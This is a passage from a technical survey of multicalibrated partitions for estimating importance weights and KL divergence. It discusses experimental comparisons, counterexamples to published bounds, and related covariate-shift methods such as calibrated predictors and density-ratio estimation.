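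The main test used mixtures of Gaussians, which are clusters of points with a bell-shaped spread. P had 5, 10 or 15 equally likely clusters, spaced far apart in the plane. R was the same mixture with every cluster shifted by 2.5 along each axis. The true divergence is 9.02 bits, or 6.25 nats. Gopalan and colleagues compared the partition with log-linear KLIEP, the original KLIEP, and uLSIF, which fits the weights by least squares. They tried the partition and log-linear KLIEP with both random forests, which combine several decision trees, and one-level trees, which compare a single coordinate with a threshold, as base classifiers. The table gives average estimates over five trials with 30,000 samples.

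| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, random forests | 6.59 | 6.03 | 5.92 |
| Log-linear KLIEP, random forests | 6.43 | 3.64 | 2.23 |
| Partition, one-level trees | 6.38 | 6.05 | 5.04 |
| Log-linear KLIEP, one-level trees | 1.97 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Original KLIEP | 5.41 | 5.02 | 4.96 |
| uLSIF | 6.68 | 5.22 | 4.39 |

With five clusters, uLSIF was slightly ahead and the two methods with random forests were nearly tied. As the number of clusters grew, log-linear KLIEP got much worse, while the partition lost little. All the estimates are too low, as the theory predicts. The shortfall is D(R‖Q), which measures how far the model still is from R. With 15 clusters, the partition's shortfall is about 3 bits, a third of the true value. With 500,000 samples, the estimate was 7.23 bits for the partition with random forests and 3.69 bits for log-linear KLIEP.

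The subgroup test treated each cluster and its shifted copy as one group. All these groups have nearly the same true divergence, so a good model should give them similar estimates. With 15 clusters and random forests, the standard deviation of the estimates across groups was 0.60 for the partition and 2.54 for log-linear KLIEP. With five clusters, the figures were 0.41 and 0.42. The 15-cluster result is the most direct evidence that the partition treats subgroups more evenly, although uLSIF's standard deviation was not much higher, at 0.74.

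In five dimensions, however, where the true value was 8.11, log-linear KLIEP with random forests came closer than the partition at 5 clusters (6.76 against 6.30) and at 10 (6.12 against 6.05). The partition was more accurate only at 15. Gopalan and colleagues still describe the partition as the most accurate method in all of these larger tests.

A second set of experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. P favoured even digits and R favoured odd ones to the same degree. When the favoured kind made up 90% of the images, the true divergence was 2.56. With random forests, the partition and log-linear KLIEP gave similar estimates, 1.96 and 1.93. The gap was larger with one-level trees, where the estimates were 1.72 and 1.18. The original KLIEP and uLSIF estimated only 0.78 and 1.08. The subgroups in these experiments were pairs of consecutive digits. They were chosen because the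 formal guarantee does not cover them, since the base classifiers cannot pick them out perfectly. The partition and log-linear KLIEP both did reasonably well on these pairs, but every method had trouble with the digits 4 and 8.

The settings limit what one can conclude from the comparison. Gopalan et al. wrote the log-linear KLIEP program themselves and report fixed settings for it and for the partition, but they tuned the original KLIEP and uLSIF automatically. Log-linear KLIEP stopped once no classifier had an advantage of 0.02 over the whole population, while the partition applied the same threshold within each cell. A difference confined to one cluster in fifteen gives a classifier a much smaller advantage over the whole population than within that cluster's cell, so the stopping rule may explain part of the gap.

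The partition had a width of 60, meaning it could keep at most 60 cells at once. Theorem 16 would require a width of about 300,000 with α′ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, even with the printed δ, so the program that performed well is far smaller than the one the theorem covers. The tested program took about 10 seconds to fit 15 clusters with random forests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, compared with 100 seconds for log-linear KLIEP and one second for each of the other two methods. The authors published their code. They measured only divergences, and did not check the sandwiching bounds for w or report how small an α the partitions achieved.

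### Other uses of the partition, and a weaker condition

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, soon took the same idea back to labelled data. They divide the domain into cells within which no c in 𝒞 has a covariance of more than α with the label y, and predict the average label in each cell. If y records whether a point came from P or R, and a fraction p of the points in cell S came from R, this covariance is p(1 − p)·(R(C|S) − P(C|S)), so the condition for importance weights is the same up to the factor p(1 − p). Without retraining, a simple adjustment of the resulting predictions does nearly as well as the best rule in 𝒞 for any convex loss function that meets mild smoothness conditions. A hospital could use one set of disease probabilities both to decide who may go for a walk and to decide who may work in a nursing home, although the harm from a mistake differs. The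 guarantee can fail when the loss is not convex.

Some comparisons of distributions require less than multicalibration. Cassandra Marcussen, Aaron Putterman and Salil Vadhan used multicalibration to study how well an efficient test can tell two distributions apart from several independent draws. They replaced the distributions with stand-ins that no small circuit can distinguish from the originals, and for which the ordinary statistical distance gives nearly the right answer. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, later showed that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for this. It requires a model to be multiaccurate and to be calibrated over the population as a whole, but not within each set. This improves the efficiency of the result, which relates tests of one size to somewhat larger tests. For an error of ε, the leading term in the larger size now grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁶,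 according to *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025), which superseded *Supersimulators*.

The weaker condition does not guarantee the sandwiching bounds. Let P be uniform on the two-bit strings, let R assign probabilities 0, 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and let 𝒞 again contain the four sets that fix one bit. Give strings ending in 0 the weight 3/4 and strings ending in 1 the weight 5/4. The true weights average 3/4 in the first group and 5/4 in the second, so the model is calibrated overall, and it matches R on all four sets. But for strings that start with 1, the floor is 1 and the average estimated weight under R is

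(3/4)·(3/4) + (1/4)·(5/4) = 7/8.

The model gives 10 a smaller weight than 11, although 10 is three times as common under R. A multicalibrated partition rules this out because it also compares P and R within each cell. Among strings ending in 0, R always produces a first bit of 1, while P does so only half the time, so Split would divide that cell.

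## What the method does and does not give under covariate shift

Gopalan and colleagues list domain adaptation among the uses of importance weights, but they prove no bound on a predictor's error under the target distribution. In their conclusion, they name divergence estimation and anomaly detection as particularly promising applications and do not mention domain adaptation. The sandwiching bounds do not limit the predictor's error, because they concern weights and not labels. A guarantee for labels can be derived from the paper's definitions in a few lines, although they do not state it.

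### A bound on target averages

Let p*(x) be the chance that an input x has label 1, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Suppose a hospital has data on patients from one city (P) whose diagnoses are known, and wants the disease rate in another city (R), which is E_R[p*(x)]. It multiplies each patient's label (1 for disease, 0 for none) by w(x) and averages the weighted labels. With exact cell weights and plenty of data, the result is E_P[w(x)p*(x)], which equals E_Q[p*(x)], where Q is P reweighted by w.

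If everyone in some set C in 𝒞 has the disease and nobody else does, the true rate is R(C) and the estimate is Q(C). Multi-accuracy keeps these within α of each other. If instead p*(x) = a₀ + Σ a_C c(x), a weighted sum of indicators of sets in 𝒞, the errors add up to at most

|E_Q[p*] − E_R[p*]| ≤ α Σ |a_C|.

The constant a₀ adds no error because Q and R both have total probability 1. If the risk is 5% for everyone, plus 10 percentage points for smokers and 20 for diabetics over sixty (invented figures), then with α = 0.01 the estimated rate is off by at most 0.003.

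If p* is a decision tree with 32 leaves, each a set in 𝒞, the sum of coefficients can reach 16 even with the best choice of a₀, so α = 0.01 guarantees only an error below 0.16. If 𝒞 contains the set {x : p*(x) ≥ t} for every threshold t, the error is at most α however complicated p* is, because p* is an average of the indicators of these sets.

The same reasoning applies to prediction error. Suppose the label depends only on x, and call the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong its error region. If this region belongs to 𝒞, the classifier's reweighted source error is within α of its target error. If every classifier in a collection has its error region in 𝒞, the one with the lowest reweighted error has a target error at most 2α above the best, because the estimate may be up to α too low for the chosen classifier and up to α too high for the best one. This is close to a domain adaptation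 theorem, but its condition is hard to check because error regions depend on the true labels, and the analyst has no labels from the target.

### What the partition adds to MaxEnt

The argument so far needs only multi-accuracy, so MaxEnt gives the same bounds. A multicalibrated partition also gives these bounds within each cell. The disease rate among source patients in a cell is within α Σ |a_C| of the rate among target patients in that cell, so the hospital can trust its estimates separately for patients with low and high weights. MaxEnt does not guarantee this. In the earlier example where MaxEnt exceeds the ceiling, it gives 00 and 01 the same weight. Half of these strings end in 1 under P but three fifths do under R, even though MaxEnt meets all its constraints exactly.

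The partition also limits variance. An average of n weighted labels has variance at most ‖w‖²/n, where ‖w‖² is the mean squared weight. Gopalan and colleagues note that ‖w‖² ≤ ‖w*‖², since each cell's weight is the average of the true weights in it. This inequality holds for any partition, multicalibrated or not, but can fail for MaxEnt. Let P be uniform on the two-bit strings and let R assign 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8 to 00, 01, 10 and 11. The mean squared weight is 288/256 for the true weights and 289/256 for MaxEnt. The difference is tiny, but with k independent copies of the example, the ratio of the MaxEnt value to the true one is (289/288)^k, which grows without limit.

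Variance can be a serious obstacle. In the Gaussian experiments on KL divergence, the true weights have a mean square of about e^12.5, or 270,000. By this measure, a hospital that somehow knew the true weights would need about 270,000 source cases to learn as much as from one labelled target case. A coarse partition has smaller weights and so less variance, but it introduces a bias. Its exact size is

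E_R[p*] − E_P[w·p*] = Σ P(S) · Cov(w*, p*),

where the sum runs over the cells and the covariance is taken under P within S. The estimate goes wrong when, inside a cell, the points with high true weights have unusually high or low label probabilities. Multicalibration keeps this covariance small if p* is a set in 𝒞 or a modest combination of such sets.

### A shift that the partition misses

Let the source P be uniform on the two-bit strings, let the target R be uniform on 00 and 11, and let 𝒞 contain the four sets that fix one bit. Each of these sets has probability 1/2 under both distributions, so the partition whose only cell is the whole domain is multicalibrated with α = 0 and gives w = 1 everywhere. Let the label be 1 when the two bits differ. The bits never differ under R, so the true target rate is 0, but the reweighted source average is 1/2.

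The sandwiching bounds still hold. For strings that start with 1, the floor is 1, the average estimated weight is 1, and the ceiling is 2. More data would not help either.

The reweighted estimate of a classifier's error rate can be wrong even when the classifier and the true label are both simple. Suppose the true label is the second bit and a classifier predicts it from the first. Both rules correspond to sets in 𝒞, but the classifier errs exactly when the bits differ. It makes no errors on the target distribution, yet the reweighted estimate of its error rate is 1/2. So 𝒞 has to contain the sets on which the classifier and the true label disagree, not just the sets for the two rules.

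If 𝒞 also contained the set "the bits differ", *Split* would produce the cells {01, 10} and {00, 11}, with the correct weights 0 and 2. The same problem arises with d bits when R is uniform on the strings with an even number of 1s. Any set that fixes at most d − 1 bits has the same probability under P and R. So even if 𝒞 contains every decision tree of depth d − 1, the partition still has a single cell, which gives an estimate that half of the target strings have an odd number of 1s.

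### Regions that the source barely covers

T₀, one of the two exceptional cells, has probability at most β under the source but may have a large probability under the target. Because of this cell, Q can fail to be multi-accurate to within α + 2β, contrary to Lemma 4.5 in the 2021 version by Gopalan and colleagues. Suppose three points s, a and b have probabilities of about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.000001 under P, and of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 under R. Suppose also that T₀ = {a, b}, so that β = 0.01, and that {b} is the only set in 𝒞. The partition meets the definition with α = 0. But Q divides the probability of T₀ between a and b in the same proportions as P, so it gives b a probability of only 0.00005 instead of 1/2.

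The correct bound is

|Q(C) − R(C)| ≤ α + β + R(T₀).

The same three points are a counterexample to the lower bound in Theorem 8 when β is positive. The bound would require an average weight of about 460,000 on {b}, where the cell's weight is 50. The counterexample does not affect the case β = 0.

To keep R(T₀) small, one has to assume that the source covers most of the target. If w* is at most B except on a region with target probability ε, then R(T₀) ≤ ε + Bβ, so β must be well below 1/B for this bound to be small.

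Adil and Błasiok (2025) have a similar condition in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*. They ask how accurate an estimated density ratio must be to give the target mean of any bounded label function. They assume that w* exceeds B/4 with target probability at most ε. Their method estimates P and R by P̂ and R̂, then weights each source example by R̂(x)/P̂(x), with any weight above B set to zero. They prove that about B²/ε² labelled examples give the mean to within a constant times ε, provided that R̂ is within ε of R in ℓ1 distance and P̂ is within ε/B of P.

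The source estimate has to be more accurate because the weights can be as large as B, so replacing P by P̂ in the weighted average changes the result by at most B times the distance between them. P̂ then cancels, leaving the average under R̂. Some dependence on B is unavoidable even when both distributions are known exactly. If a region has target probability 2ε and all its weights exceed B, its source probability is below 2ε/B, so the analyst needs about B/ε draws to see one labelled example from it.

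If P is known, the condition of Adil and Błasiok requires Q to be close to R on every set, whereas multi-accuracy requires this only for sets in 𝒞. The two-bit example fails their condition by a wide margin. To meet the condition from samples, Adil and Błasiok make assumptions about the distributions. When P and R belong to the same exponential family, meaning that log w* is a linear function of D known features, they show that logistic regression works with on the order of B⁴D/ε⁸ samples, where B now limits how far apart the distributions are. This number is polynomial but large, since 1/ε⁸ alone is 100 million at ε = 0.1. For d-dimensional Gaussians that are close together, a method designed for them needs only about d²/ε² samples.

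Many older analyses assume that w* has an upper limit. This assumption fails even for two normal distributions with the same variance and different means, so Adil and Błasiok limit only the probability of large weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) also estimates ratios with no upper limit and uses them to weight source data when training a predictor.

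### Calibrating the predictor instead of the weights

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, took a different route. Reingold was again one of the authors. They train a predictor f on labelled source data alone, then estimate the target mean by averaging f(x) over an unlabelled target sample. The analyst chooses a class of plausible density ratios and requires that for every c in it,

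|E_P[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α.

They call this multicalibration, though they note in a footnote that it is the weaker variant often called multiaccuracy. The MCBoost algorithm achieves it by repeatedly fitting a regression to the errors y − f(x) and correcting f until no substantial pattern remains in them.

Their theorem compares f with weighting the source data by any ratio c in the class. On any target, the error of f exceeds the error from weighting by at most α + Δ, where Δ = E_P|c(x) − w*(x)|. The reason is that

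E_R[y − f] = E_P[w*·(y − f)] = E_P[c·(y − f)] + E_P[(w* − c)·(y − f)].

The first term on the right is at most α in size. The second is at most Δ, because labels and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. The total error of f is therefore at most α + Δ, which is slightly stronger than the theorem. If the class contains the true ratio, the error is at most α, even though nobody knew the target when training f.

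Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys, with 20,050 adults in the source and 19,738 in the target. They estimated the share of people who died within 15 years. That share was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target, partly because the proportion of people aged 75 or over was twice as high in the source. The table gives the true target rates and the errors of four methods, in percentage points.

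| Group | True rate | Source average | Weighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

The multicalibrated forest was more accurate than weighting in nine of the twelve groups examined, and more accurate than the ordinary forest in eleven. It did poorly for the youngest adults, where its error was 79% of the true rate. A forest trained on weighted source data had the smallest overall error, 0.35 points, but it needs a target sample during training.

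A second experiment shows how much the choice of class matters. It used 31,319 online interviews to estimate turnout in the 2014 midterm elections under artificial shifts of increasing strength. When MCBoost used ridge regression, a form of linear regression, to find patterns, errors stayed low overall. With decision trees, errors stayed low for shifts generated by a tree but became considerable for shifts generated by a logistic formula. Weighting was nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely.

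The two routes make opposite demands:

| | Multicalibrated partition | Calibrated predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed for fitting | Unlabelled source and target samples | Labelled source sample |
| What the class must capture | Label probability or error region | Density ratio |
| Reusable for | Other labels on the same two populations | Other targets with the same label |
| For a new target | Build a new partition | Average the predictions over a target sample |

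In the two-bit example, the partition fails because the algorithm that builds it uses no labels. Labelled source data would show that the label is 1 when the bits differ, and a predictor that fits this data gives the correct target rate of 0. But calibration alone does not guarantee the correct rate. If the class contains only functions of a single bit, a constant prediction of 1/2 meets the calibration requirement exactly, yet it gives the same wrong answer as the partition.

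Weighting has no clear theoretical advantage over prediction, even when the label function is well behaved. Adil and Błasiok examine kernel mean matching, a popular weighting method, for label functions in a suitable function space. The method's standard guarantee requires about as many samples as fitting the label function on source data and averaging the fitted function over the target. They add that the method often does better in practice, which the standard analysis does not explain.

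### Later results on transfer

Ye and Li (2026) have since broadened the guarantee for predictors. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, they show that boosting calibrates a predictor for sums of the functions it uses to find errors, as well as for the individual functions. A sum of many small trees can approximate density ratios that no single tree can. The error on the target then depends on the root-mean-square distance between the true ratio and such a sum. Their theorem also covers training data from several sources, and predictions of quantiles instead of averages.

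Calibration itself can carry over to the target. If a predictor is calibrated on the source for every product of a candidate ratio w̃ and a group indicator, and labels lie between 0 and 1, then its calibration error on those groups in the target is at most α plus the distance between w̃ and w*. Rare groups remain a problem, as they were for the sandwiching bounds. If the target is a subgroup that makes up 1% of the source, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 100α.

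In simulations, Ye and Li found that tree-based corrections reduced errors much more than constant or linear ones did, both on nonlinear subgroups and on shifted populations. They suggest trees as a safer default when the analyst knows little about the likely shift. In the turnout experiment, however, the trees did worse than a linear method when the shift followed a logistic formula.

An accurate average does not make individual predictions accurate. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every target in a given collection. The class must remain the same when its functions are multiplied by the relevant density ratios, and it must be able to detect any worthwhile improvement. For a predictor with ten possible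 values to come within 0.03 of the optimum, the theorem requires a mean squared calibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Wu and colleagues also consider concept shift, in which the chance of a label given the input changes between source and target. Even the true weights R(x)/P(x) do not correct for this, because they depend only on the inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore use functions of both input and label. If these include the ratios of the joint distributions, no adjustment of the predictor's outputs can reduce its squared error by more than 2√α on any target in the collection, where α is now the mean squared calibration error. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, because a predictor that used the inputs differently might do better. In one of their examples, X₁ influences the label Y, and Y influences X₂. The best predictor on the source uses both inputs, but it fails their extended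 calibration condition for the function Y − X₂, while a predictor that uses only X₁ meets it.
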